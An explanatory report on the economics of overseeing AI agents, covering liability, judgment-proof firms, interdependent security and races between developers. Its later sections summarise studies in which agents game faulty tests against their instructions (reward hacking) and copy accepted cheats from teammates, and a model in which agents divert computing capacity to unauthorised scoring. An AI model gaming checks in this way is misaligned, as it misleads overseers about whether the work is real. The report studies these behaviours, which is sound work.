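A court can make a firm count outsiders' losses by ordering it to pay for them. If the example firm had to cover all $50m in losses from an incident, its private optimum would rise from $347,000 to the social optimum of $900,000. Liability has this effect only if the firm can pay. The example firm owns only $20m, so the last $30m of losses doesn't affect how much it spends on oversight.

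A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it is legally liable for. Some firms are judgment-proof because they are small, and others arrange their finances to avoid paying. A firm that can pay may also not have to, because the law does not cover the harm or a contract passes the liability to someone else.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how much care people take when their assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. A person who owns $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose.

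Write W for the firm's assets. In the terms of the Gordon–Loeb model, the firm minimises

z + S(z,v) · min(L + E, W),

where min means the smaller of the two amounts. For the example firm the smaller amount is its $20m of assets, so

z* = (√(avW) − 1)/a.

With a = 10 per $m and v = 0.2, avW is 40 and the firm spends about $532,000. Strict liability closes only a third of the gap between $347,000 and $900,000. This is the same budget as when the firm risked losing $10m of business, so the yearly waste again falls by more than two thirds.

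Outsiders still recover at most a quarter of their losses when an incident happens. The firm's own losses use up $10m of its assets, which leaves $10m to cover $40m of harm to outsiders.

### Negligence

Under a negligence rule, the firm pays for harm to outsiders only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose courts require the socially optimal $900,000 of oversight. A firm that obeys still faces a 2% chance of losing its own $10m, so its total cost is $1.1m a year. A firm that disobeys is in the same position as under strict liability, and the lowest total cost it can reach is

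(2√(avW) − 1)/a.

With $20m of assets this comes to about $1.165m, so the example firm obeys the rule and saves $65,000 a year. Obeying and ignoring the rule cost the same for a firm with $18m of assets. A firm with slightly less ignores the rule and spends about $500,000, while a firm with slightly more obeys it and spends the full $900,000.

| Firm's assets | Left for outsiders after the firm's own loss | Oversight under strict liability | Oversight under negligence |
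|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | $0 | $347,000 | $347,000 |
| $15m | $5m | $448,000 | $448,000 |
| $20m | $10m | $532,000 | $900,000 |
| $30m | $20m | $675,000 | $900,000 |
| $50m | $40m | $900,000 | $900,000 |

Negligence works better for firms in the middle of the table because they gain more from taking care. With enough oversight, they no longer have to pay outsiders at all, whereas under strict liability more oversight only makes a payout less likely.

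If the firm has $20m, outsiders are also better off under negligence, even though a firm that takes the required care pays them nothing. Under strict liability they receive $10m per incident, but the yearly risk of an incident stays at 3.2%, so their uncompensated losses average $949,000 a year. Under negligence the risk is 2% and those losses average $800,000. If the firm had more than about $23m, outsiders would do better under strict liability, because the firm would pay them more after an incident.

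One disadvantage of negligence, Shavell points out, is that a careful firm doesn't pay for the harm that remains. With $900,000 of oversight, the example firm's agents cost society $1.9m a year but cost the firm only $1.1m. If they earn $1.5m, the firm will keep running them at a net loss to society of $400,000. Strict liability would stop this only if the firm had enough assets to pay for the harm. With $20m in assets, running the agents would cost the firm $1.165m under strict liability, so it would still run them.

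### What courts would have to know

Shavell's comparison assumes that courts can observe how much care a firm took and know how much it should have taken. No court could work out the $900,000 figure, because even the firm can only guess at the formula behind it. A judge would more likely ask whether the firm had taken particular precautions, such as having a person approve large payments.

Setting the standard too high can lead a firm to spend less on oversight. The example firm would obey any standard up to about $980,000. If a court demanded $1m, the firm would do better to ignore the standard and spend $532,000.

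Outsiders must also be able to trace the harm to the firm. If they could do so only half the time, an incident would cost the example firm $15m on average, which is its own $10m loss plus half of the $10m it has left. The firm would then spend $448,000 on oversight under strict liability, and it would no longer meet a negligence standard that required $900,000. Much of the evidence is in the agent's logs, which the firm keeps, so a firm that expects to lose in court has a reason to keep poor logs.

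In Miceli and Segerson (2002), *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, victims sue only if they can collect more than the case costs them. If a trial would cost each side $1m, nobody would sue a firm with less than $2m, because after paying for its defence the firm would have too little left to cover the victim's costs. Liability would then give that firm no reason to take care. A slightly richer firm might spend on care just to bring its remaining assets below $2m, so that nobody would sue it.

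### When oversight uses up the firm's assets

Shavell treats care as effort, which doesn't reduce what the firm owns. Overseeing agents mostly costs money, and victims can't claim money the firm has already spent. The economist T. Randolph Beard showed in 1990 that this can reverse Shavell's result, leading a firm that can't pay for all the harm to take more care than is best for society.

Miceli and Segerson give a simplified version. The firm now has W − z left to lose, and its best spend satisfies

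−S_z(z,v)(W − z) = 1 − S(z,v).

The right-hand side is what one more dollar of oversight costs the firm. It is less than a dollar because, if an incident happens anyway, the firm would have lost that dollar to its victims. When the chance of an incident is 40%, the dollar effectively costs the firm 60 cents. If this discount is large enough, it outweighs the effect of having too few assets.

For the example firm, the discount is about three cents. Its spending under strict liability rises from $532,000 to $534,000, and it starts to obey the negligence rule at about $18.5m in assets instead of $18m. It would spend more than the social optimum only if its assets were between about $49.9m and $50.9m, and then by at most $10,000. Beard's reversal could matter for a small firm that expects an incident most years, but it does little to protect outsiders against rare incidents.

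### Rare and very large losses

The gap widens as the harm grows, even if the expected loss stays the same. Suppose a firm has $500m of assets and, without oversight, a 10% chance each year of causing $50m of harm. It can pay in full, so under strict liability it spends the optimal $607,000.

Now suppose the same firm faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $5bn of harm. The expected loss is still $5m, and the socially optimal spending on oversight is still $607,000. But the firm can lose only $500m, so its own expected loss is $500,000 and it spends about $124,000. That cuts the yearly risk to about 1 in 2,200, whereas spending $607,000 would have cut it to about 1 in 7,100.

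A negligence rule would not help here. If all the harm falls on outsiders, then under this loss-probability function a firm obeys the optimal standard only when its assets exceed a quarter of the harm. For a $5bn loss the threshold is $1.25bn, so the firm with $500m would ignore the rule.

Whether a firm is judgment-proof depends on everything its owners would lose in bankruptcy, including the value of future profits. A large AI developer may therefore have far more at stake than its cash. A small deployer whose agents can reach many other companies' systems is more likely to be judgment-proof.

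### Firms that arrange to be unable to pay

The analysis so far treats the firm's assets as fixed, but its owners can change them. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) describes New York taxi owners who borrowed heavily against their medallions, the licences to run a cab. A medallion was worth about $275,000, but lenders had first claim on it, so accident victims could often collect little. Owners of large fleets also split them into companies with two or three medallions each.

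The example firm could similarly borrow $10m against its assets and pay the money to its shareholders, which would leave only $10m at risk. The firm's own losses from an incident would use up all of that, so strict liability would have no effect and the oversight budget would fall back to $347,000.

Borrowing does not always reduce care, though. In Che and Spier's example, an entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a medallion and earns $200 with it. An accident would do $1,000 of damage, and $18 worth of extra care would reduce its probability from 20% to 10%. The entrepreneur's decision depends on who gets paid first after an accident:

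- If the lender has first claim on the medallion, the entrepreneur stands to lose the $200. Care saves 10% of that, or $20, so it is worth $18.
- If victims come before the lender, the lender charges about 11% interest to cover the risk. The entrepreneur then has only $167 to lose, care saves $16.70, and it is no longer worthwhile.
- If the entrepreneur also borrows against the $200 and spends the money, they have nothing left to lose and no reason to take care.

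Paying victims before lenders therefore discourages excessive borrowing but can also discourage care. Che and Spier propose paying lenders first only up to a fixed amount, which in this example would be the $300 needed to buy the medallion.

Evidence on how often firms do this is mixed. Che and Spier cite one study that attributed a 20% rise in the number of small US corporations between 1967 and 1980 to large companies handing risky work to small ones. Another found that oil companies responded to greater liability by bringing more of their operations in-house.

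### Evidence from oil wells

The best test of Shavell's theory comes from Texas, where oil and gas producers could once escape clean-up costs by going bankrupt. A 2001 law made them post a bond, a guarantee that pays if the firm does not. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses this change to measure how firms behave when bankruptcy protects them less.

The rule took effect in March 2002, but each firm had to comply only when it next renewed its annual licence. The state assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose their deadlines. Boomhower could therefore compare firms that already had bonds with firms that did not yet need them. A fifth of producers had yearly revenue below about $27,000 in 2010 dollars, while sealing an old well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to the NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*.

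The rule drove 5% to 7% of firms out of the industry in its first year, on top of the roughly 10% that would normally have left. Boomhower estimates that 28% of the smallest fifth of producers left that year, up from 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate stayed at 7%.

| Outcome in Texas | Change after the rule |
|---|---|
| Wells abandoned unsealed, per lease, by firms leaving the industry | −65% |
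| The same, for the smallest 80% of firms | −76% |
| Violations of water protection rules | −22% to −24% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from wells) | −69% |
| Blowouts, compared with Louisiana | −51% |
| Oil and gas output of the smallest 80% of firms | about −5% |

The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that large producers' violations hardly changed. Shavell's theory predicts this, since large firms could already pay for the damage they did. Most of the lost output moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

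Part of the improvement came from many of the worst firms leaving, rather than from firms taking more care. The blowout figures are less certain than the rest because Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms and had to compare statewide totals over time. The comparison with Louisiana, which had no such rule change, makes it less likely that a wider trend explains the whole fall.

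Firms may still be moving liabilities out of reach. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, finds that owners often sell low-revenue oil and gas wells to firms with less revenue. The wells keep producing similar amounts, but the new owners are less likely to seal them. The data cover four states, including Texas, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026). Lower operating costs might explain some of the sales, but they would not explain why the buyers seal fewer wells.

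A company could transfer its riskiest agents to a small contractor in the same way, and much more easily than it could transfer an oil well.

### Evidence from factories

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied large companies that own their factories through subsidiaries. US law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, and cleanup costs an average of $43m for sites on the government's priority list. If a subsidiary couldn't pay, courts in some regions used to make a parent company that controlled it pay instead. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that ordinary control was not enough to make the parent liable. Parents in other regions already had this protection, so Akey and Appel used their plants as a comparison group.

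Their data cover the plants of 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. The main estimates compare plants with the same parent and the same chemicals in regions whose rules differed before the ruling. Where parents gained protection, plants released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground and became 15% to 17% less likely to change their production processes to reduce pollution. Output and employment did not change measurably, so the extra pollution seems to come from less care rather than more production.

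The effects were concentrated in subsidiaries with weaker finances, whose parents gained the most from the ruling. Plants without a parent company did not pollute more. Akey and Appel also found that shares in the parents with the most affected plants rose by roughly 1% relative to other firms' shares around the court hearing, though not when the court announced its decision.

An increase of 5% to 9% is small compared with the changes in Texas. But the ruling only narrowed one route to the parent's money, and other environmental rules still applied to working plants. Both studies support the claim that firms take less care when they can avoid paying. Neither gives a number that a firm or regulator could apply to AI agents, which can do damage within hours, while the firm running them is still in business.

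### Who is liable for an agent's harm

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives member states until December 9, 2026 to treat software, including AI, as a product. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that develops an agent or sells it under its own brand will be liable, even if it was not at fault, when a defect injures someone, harms their mental health or destroys data they don't use for work. The company can't use a contract to avoid liability to the victim.

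Some countries will miss the deadline. Five days before it, Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Januschewsky adds that a manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply a security update, as long as it controls the software.

The directive would do little for the outsiders in the running example because it does not cover purely financial losses. A supplier that lost money to a misdirected payment would have to rely on other law. A deployer that merely uses someone else's agent also does not count as its manufacturer, even though the deployer decides which accounts the agent can reach.

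A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, could have filled some of this gap by helping victims prove fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, and that a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

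Part of the dispute concerns harm that an agent does during testing, before anyone sells it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, links the renewed calls for legislation to recent incidents of this kind. Product liability fits such incidents poorly, since the agent may not yet be a product on the market.

The US has no general federal law on liability for AI. Victims mostly rely on state negligence law, so they must show that a firm failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Many states restrict negligence claims for financial losses that involve no injury or property damage, which could again leave the example firm's suppliers without a remedy. States also make manufacturers strictly liable for some defective products, but courts have not settled when software counts as a product.

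Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that it took reasonable care or that someone else was at fault, so the US position for deployers is closer to negligence than to strict liability. In the earlier calculation, a firm with assets between $18m and $50m oversees its agents more under negligence than under strict liability, provided that courts can judge that oversight. But outsiders are better off under negligence only if the firm's assets are between $18m and about $23m.

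### How contracts move the risk

A developer and a deployer can agree who pays for a loss. Business software contracts commonly limit what the supplier owes, often to about a year's fees. If the example firm paid its developer $500,000 a year under such a limit, it could recover at most 1% of a $50m loss from the developer, even if a fault in the model caused the loss.

How a contract divides liability matters less when both companies can pay. If a deployer has to bear the losses, it can demand a safer model or a lower price. But when a contract moves a $50m risk from a developer worth billions to a deployer with $20m, $30m of that risk no longer gives either company a reason to take care. Outsiders never signed the contract, so they may still be able to sue the developer, but they would have to show that the developer was at fault or that its product was defective.

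If the developer bore all the risk, the deployer would have less reason to be careful when setting the agent's permissions and deciding which payments need approval. Ideally, each company would pay for the failures it could have prevented more cheaply than the other, but it is often hard to tell whether a bad payment resulted from the model or from the access it had.

Companies can also push losses onto customers. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on October 13, 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details would bear any resulting losses. That gives customers a reason to be careful with agents, but most can't check how well the company behind an agent oversees it.

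### Whether unclear law discourages monitoring

ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that legal uncertainty makes firms monitor their agents too little. In comments to NIST, the US standards agency, it gives the example of a hospital whose agent helps process insurance claims. The hospital needs detailed logs to detect attacks and billing errors, but those logs can contain medical records that privacy law requires it to collect sparingly.

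The US Federal Trade Commission acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for using AI surveillance without reasonable safeguards, but it also ordered the alcohol delivery company Drizly to delete data it no longer needed. ICLE expects firms to worry more about collecting too much data than about collecting too little. An unlawful log is a specific violation that someone can take to court, whereas the harm from a missing log is spread out and hard to trace.

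The size of the effect depends on how much the uncertainty adds to costs. If legal advice and the risk of fines added 20% to every dollar of oversight, the example firm, counting only its own losses, would buy $308,000 of oversight instead of $347,000. If they doubled the cost, it would buy $216,000. A one-time fee for a legal opinion covering all monitoring would not change the best amount unless the fee was so high that the firm gave up on oversight. Small deployers are the most likely to give up because they have fewer agents to spread the fee across.

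ICLE has no direct measurements of how much monitoring firms have abandoned. It cites a study in which the EU's data protection regulation led about a third of apps to leave Google's app store, but apps leaving because of privacy rules are weak evidence of how firms decide whether to log their agents' actions.

Uncertainty about how much care the law requires can have the opposite effect. Suppose a firm with $50m of assets thinks a court is equally likely to require $900,000 or $1.1m of oversight. If it spends $900,000, its expected total cost is $1.5m, including possible compensation to outsiders. If it spends $1.1m, it meets either standard and its total cost falls to about $1.27m, so it should spend more than the social optimum. Clearer rules on how much oversight is enough could therefore reduce monitoring, though clearer rules on what firms may log would probably increase it.

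## When firms' risks depend on one another

The example firm's budget has so far covered losses that its own agents cause. A partner's agents can also cause it losses, which closer oversight of its own agents does not prevent. An interdependent risk is a risk to one firm that depends on other firms' precautions. It can leave every firm spending too little even when none has misjudged its own interest.

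### Two firms that can harm each other

Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, studied airlines that transfer bags to one another. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but it also carries bags that other airlines accepted. In 1988, a bomb in a transferred bag destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. In a more general paper, also titled *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther (2004) recount that terrorists checked the bag in at Malta. Nobody inspected it at Frankfurt or London, because staff at both airports assumed it had been inspected in Malta.

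Suppose two firms' agents have access to each other's systems. Each firm can pay c = $0.9m a year for protection that stops all failures by its own agents. Without protection, a firm has a p = 10% chance of losing L = $10m through its own agents and a q = 20% chance of passing a $10m loss to the other firm. Kunreuther and Heal assume that a second loss adds no damage, as would be the case if both losses came from leaks of the same customer database.

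| Expected yearly cost | Firm B protects | Firm B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A protects | A $0.9m, B $0.9m | A $2.9m, B $1.0m |
| Firm A does not | A $1.0m, B $2.9m | A $2.8m, B $2.8m |

If neither firm protects, each expects to lose pL + (1 − p)qL. That is $1m from its own agents plus 90% of $2m from the other firm's, because the second loss matters only if the first hasn't happened.

If B protects, A pays $0.9m with protection and $1m without, so A protects. If B does not, A pays $2.9m with protection and $2.8m without, so A doesn't protect either. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both firms protect and one where neither does, meaning that in each case no firm can do better by changing its choice alone. Each firm pays $1.9m a year more when neither protects than when both do.

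A's protection saves pL, or $1m, if B also protects. If B does not, there is a 20% chance that B's agents would have caused the loss anyway, so A's protection saves only pL(1 − q), or $0.8m. The firms can get stuck with neither protecting when protection costs each of them between $0.8m and $1m.

| Cost of protection per firm | What the firms do | Cheapest for the two together |
|---|---|---|
| Below $0.8m | Both protect | Both protect |
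| $0.8m to $1m | Both protect or neither does | Both protect |
| $1m to $2.8m | Neither protects | Both protect |
| Above $2.8m | Neither protects | Neither protects |

Between $1m and $2.8m, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Each saves money by leaving itself unprotected, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both protected themselves. The external harm is the same kind that outsiders suffer, except that each firm imposes it on the other. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses Kunreuther and Heal's effect as the basis of a theorem on underinvestment.

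Between $0.8m and $1m the problem is easier to solve, because each firm wants to protect once it is confident that the other will. A charge of slightly more than $100,000 on unprotected firms would also solve it. Protection would then be cheaper whatever the other firm did, so both would protect and neither would pay the charge.

This range is pqL wide, so it depends on how often failures spread. In Kunreuther and Heal's figures, an unprotected firm is twice as likely to harm the other firm as to harm itself, which seems high for most business partners. If only one in five of a firm's failures spread, q would be 2%. The firms could then get stuck only if protection cost between $980,000 and $1m, and they would face the prisoner's dilemma from there up to $1.18m.

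### How one firm can tip the others

With more than two firms, a single firm can sometimes move all the others from the bad equilibrium to the good one, which Heal and Kunreuther call tipping. In their example, scaled here to a $10m loss, protection costs two small firms $850,000 each and a well-connected firm $2m. An unprotected small firm has a 10% chance of harming itself and a 10% chance of harming each of the others. For the well-connected firm, these chances are 20% and 30%.

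If no other firm protects itself, protection saves a small firm $630,000 and the well-connected firm $1.62m. Neither amount covers the cost of protection, so no firm protects itself. Each small firm expects to lose $4.33m a year, and the well-connected firm expects to lose $3.52m.

Once the well-connected firm buys protection, protection saves each small firm at least $900,000, so both buy it too. The small firms' yearly costs fall to $850,000 each and the well-connected firm's to $2m. If protection cost one of the small firms $950,000, that firm would wait until the other had bought it and then do the same. Heal and Kunreuther call this cascading.

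The well-connected firm may still refuse to go first, because it would be $380,000 worse off if the others did not follow. The small firms could pay it that much and each still save more than $3m. Paying each of the three firms enough to invest in protection even if the other two did not would cost $820,000 in total.

The firms most able to tip others into investing in oversight are those that pass on the most harm, which need not be the largest. A payroll company whose agents log in to thousands of clients' systems could matter more than a much bigger manufacturer whose agents work only on its own. Firms can also organise to raise oversight together. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require its members to screen bags and let them refuse transfers from airlines that don't. A group of companies could similarly refuse access to agents whose owners fall short of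 a common standard.

### Suppliers' agents and shared models

Suppliers' agents that work inside a firm's systems can spread harm further than a bag, which destroys only one plane. A hacker who gets into a network through one unprotected computer can often reach all the others. Kunreuther and Heal show that if a failure can reach every other firm and nobody else protects, protection saves a firm only pL(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, which shrinks as the number of firms, n, grows. The table uses the same p, q and L as before.

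| Number of firms | Saving if a failure can reach only one other firm | Saving if it can reach all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| 5 | $815,000 | $410,000 |
| 10 | $817,000 | $134,000 |
| 20 | $818,000 | $14,000 |

In both columns, protection saves $1m if everyone else protects. In a fully connected group of 20, a firm could therefore gain a lot from protection or almost nothing, depending on how many of the other 19 it expects to protect themselves. The calculation keeps q at 20% for every pair of firms, but a company with many suppliers may give each of them narrower access, which would make the drop less steep.

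Firms can also fail together without any contact between them. If many firms run agents on the same model, one fault in the model can harm them all in the same week, as CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed millions of computers at once. Suppose 100 firms each have a 2% chance of an incident in a year, so that on average two of them have one. If the risks are independent, ten or more firms will have incidents in the same year less than once in 10,000 years. If a single shared fault causes all the incidents, all 100 firms will have one together about once in 50 years.

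A firm's expected loss is the same whether or not other firms share the fault, so a shared fault gives it no reason to spend more on oversight. That would change if failing at the same time as other firms made its own loss larger, for instance because every specialist who could repair its systems was already busy. For society, 100 simultaneous failures would be more harmful than 100 separate ones, because customers would have no working competitor to switch to.

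Sharing a model also gives each firm less reason to look for faults in it. Heal and Kunreuther analyse a similar problem in research, where one company's discovery helps its rivals. Suppose a test has a 50% chance of finding a fault, and fixing the fault is worth $1m to each of two firms. A firm would pay up to $500,000 for the test if the other did nothing, but only $250,000 if the other was also testing and would share its results. The first test is worth $1m to the two firms together, but neither will run it if it costs $700,000. The model's developer is better placed to test because one fix protects every customer. Whether it tests enough depends on how much of its customers' losses it bears, or how much it can charge them for preventing those losses.

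### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents that read one another's work can also copy bad behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to find out how easily this happens. Each agent got a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Agents were instructed not to tamper with the tests or write code that recognised them, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly. An agent could therefore pass the faulty test only by cheating.

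Some agents worked alone. Others could open a record of their teammates' code, which usually labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which produced these results:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a note that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
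| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A record containing an accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. A monitor that rejects bad work therefore prevents only part of the harm if other agents can still read that work. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

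In a larger experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent saw six neighbours' unlabelled code. On the first problem, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, against 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

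Warnings helped most when they came early. When honest agents in the networks warned that the test was faulty, cheating reached only 12% instead of 30%. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did so if the record already showed the cheat as accepted. A firm therefore gets more for its money by checking work before its agents share it than by checking later.

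Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on the next problem in the same conversation: 70% did, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so restarting agents between tasks may be a cheap precaution.

The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When the other models could see one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%.

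These experiments show that agents copy one another within a single system. They do not measure how often cheating spreads between companies, which could happen only if the companies' agents read the same code or records. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) offers some evidence from outside the laboratory. It analyses the records of the Hugging Face attack and describes agents that reasoned carefully, cited their instructions and joined in anyway.

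### When agents divert computing capacity

Pinter models a link between firms that runs through the whole economy. Each firm's agents control a fixed amount of computing capacity. They use an amount a for the firm's work and divert the rest, b, to an unauthorised task, such as gaming a test instead of writing software that works. Pinter assumes that the agents pursue both the firm's profit and the score they get from the diverted work. They divert capacity until one more unit would cost as much expected profit as it adds to the score:

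mΠ′(a) = ψ/(b₀ + b).

Here Π′(a) is the profit from one more unit of useful capacity, and m is the share of its income the firm expects to keep after allowing for an economy-wide loss. The weight agents put on the score is ψ, and b₀ determines how quickly the reward for diverting more capacity declines.

Price changes restrain how much capacity the agents divert. When they all divert more, useful capacity becomes scarcer and each remaining unit is worth more. Firms with less useful AI also want fewer workers, which lowers wages and makes useful work even more profitable. With the numbers in Pinter's main illustration, halving useful capacity raises the profit from one more unit by about 59% if wages stay the same and by 74% once they have fallen.

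The risk of a common loss weakens this restraint. If X is the total capacity diverted, the probability of the loss is 1 − e^(−ξX), where ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. The loss destroys part of everyone's income but does not change the agents' scores. More diversion therefore lowers m, which makes useful work less attractive relative to the score and leads agents to divert more. If the loss reduced scores and profits by the same proportion, this feedback would disappear.

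Strong feedback can produce both a good and a bad equilibrium. In Pinter's illustration, a common loss destroys 99% of income. The same agents may divert about 3% of capacity and face a 14% chance of the loss, or divert about 87% and face a 99% chance. A third equilibrium exists at 35%, but small errors in agents' expectations would move the economy away from it. If losses are milder or diversion affects risk less, there is only one equilibrium.

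Pinter also considers a single AI provider that directs the agents of many firms. Such a provider would take into account that diversion endangers all its clients, which is a reason to divert less, but also that it keeps their wages down, which is a reason to divert more. Relying on one provider could therefore make the problem better or worse.

### Whether firms buy too little verification

In an extension of the model, firms can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to score well with code that doesn't work. Verification of intensity s reduces the weight on the score from ψ to ψe^(−s), so an s of about 0.7 halves the weight. Each additional unit of s costs more than the last.

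When all firms verify more, wages rise. Each owner ignores this, so the agents do less useful work than the owner expected. Without the risk of a common loss, firms would therefore buy slightly too much verification, and a small coordinated cut would make people better off. With that risk, verification also protects everyone else, which is a reason for firms to buy more. Either effect can be larger, so firms may buy too much or too little.

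Moving money from AI capacity to verification avoids the problem with wages. In Pinter's numerical example, a firm installs 1.196 units of capacity, of which its agents divert 0.443. It sets verification, s, at 0.812, which cuts the weight on the score by 56%. Raising s by 0.01 costs as much as 0.0054 units of capacity. If every firm gives up that much capacity to pay for the increase in s, its agents do almost the same amount of useful work, so wages barely move. Nearly all of the capacity given up is capacity the agents would have diverted. The common loss becomes less likely and total spending stays the same, so welfare rises.

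Firms in this model therefore spend too little on verification relative to capacity if diversion makes a common loss more likely. This result applies to small shifts in spending from the levels firms would choose themselves. It does not establish how large the best shift would be.

Pinter had no data on how much capacity real agents divert, so the main parameter values come from language models' estimates. Versions of Grok, GPT, Gemini and Claude each gave three assessments of an imaginary economy with 10,000 software firms. Their central answers imply that agents divert 1% to 6.6% of capacity and that the yearly chance of a common loss is 0.1% to 1.3%. At these values there is only one equilibrium, and feedback from the common loss adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

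The low level of diversion comes mostly from the language models' answers, which are not measurements, rather than from Pinter's model. The language models also described 36 other scenarios, two of which imply a 68% and an 83% chance of a common loss. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory.

### Which assumptions produce underinvestment

Firms in both models ignore some of the harm they do to others, and both models can have a good and a bad equilibrium. In Kunreuther and Heal's model, the bad equilibrium arises because one firm's carelessness makes protection less valuable to another, so firms give up on it. In Pinter's basic model, it arises because agents divert more when they expect a common loss, even though no firm has changed its oversight. Only Pinter's model includes wages, which is why firms in it can buy too much verification.

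Kunreuther and Heal's bad equilibrium depends on the assumption that a second loss adds no damage. If losses add up, as they do with wrong payments, protection saves a firm $1m whatever the other firm does. Firms can then no longer get stuck in the bad equilibrium when protection costs between $0.8m and $1m. The prisoner's dilemma remains, and it extends to costs of up to $3m instead of $2.8m.

The firms must also face an all-or-nothing choice. The example firm can buy oversight in small amounts, and its best spend without interdependence is $347,000. If there is a chance Q that a partner's agents cause the same $10m loss, the best spend becomes

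z* = (√(avL(1 − Q)) − 1)/a.

When Q is 20%, the firm still spends on oversight, but its budget falls to $300,000. Two such firms would settle on a single pair of budgets.

A third assumption is that protection covers only a firm's own agents. Heal and Kunreuther also consider complete protection, which stops a firm from harming others and from being harmed, as when an airline also screens transferred bags. A firm might come close to complete protection by cutting off outside agents and keeping its own away from partners' systems. With the two firms' figures, if this protection cost between $1m and $2.8m, one firm would protect even if the other did not. Having one firm protect is also the cheapest outcome for the two together. Underinvestment appears only when protection costs between $2.8m and $4.6m, because one firm should then protect but neither does.

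Attackers who choose their targets can reverse the result. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) argues that each firm's defences send attackers to other firms, so firms spend too much on not being the most attractive target. It also suggests, by analogy rather than proof, that they underinvest in another kind of defence. Kunreuther and Heal point out that a visible burglar alarm moves crime to other houses, while a hidden one can deter thieves from the whole neighbourhood. They cite a study of LoJack, a hidden tracking device for cars, which found that buyers received less than a tenth of its benefit to society. Firms may therefore overspend on defences that attackers can see and underspend on hidden monitoring. This overspending applies only to deliberate attacks, because an agent's own mistakes do not move to another firm when oversight improves.

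## Competition, delay and customers who cannot see oversight

Oversight can reduce a firm's sales as well as raise its expenses. Checks slow agents down and postpone new products, and some customers won't wait. Careful oversight could also win customers, but only if they can tell which firms are careful.

### Sales lost to faster rivals

Suppose that for every dollar the example firm spends on oversight, delays lose it another 50 cents of profit to rivals. A dollar of oversight then has to prevent $1.50 of expected loss to be worth buying. If k is the full cost to the firm of one dollar of oversight, the best spend becomes

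z* = (√(avL/k) − 1)/a.

With k at 1.5, the firm's private optimum falls from $347,000 to $265,000.

Rivals gain most of the 50 cents the firm loses, so that part isn't a cost to the industry as a whole. If every firm took the same extra time, none would lose customers to the others and k would fall back towards 1. A firm deciding alone can't assume the others will take that time, so it spends less on oversight than the firms would if they decided together.

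Delaying a release also adds to the cost of oversight. An audit that costs $50,000 and delays a product by a month costs the firm $150,000 in total if the product would have earned $100,000 in that month. The total is higher if customers sign with a rival during the delay and stay there for years. Delay is especially costly for developers of the most capable AI models, because they expect the leader to win a very large market.

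### A race between developers

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models N developers, or labs, during a period in which AI increasingly does AI research. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A higher share gets it sooner to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Three things determine what that is worth to the lab:

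- A catastrophe at any lab, such as losing control of a model, wipes out every lab's future profits.
- Each month of delay makes those profits worth less, at a discount rate r.
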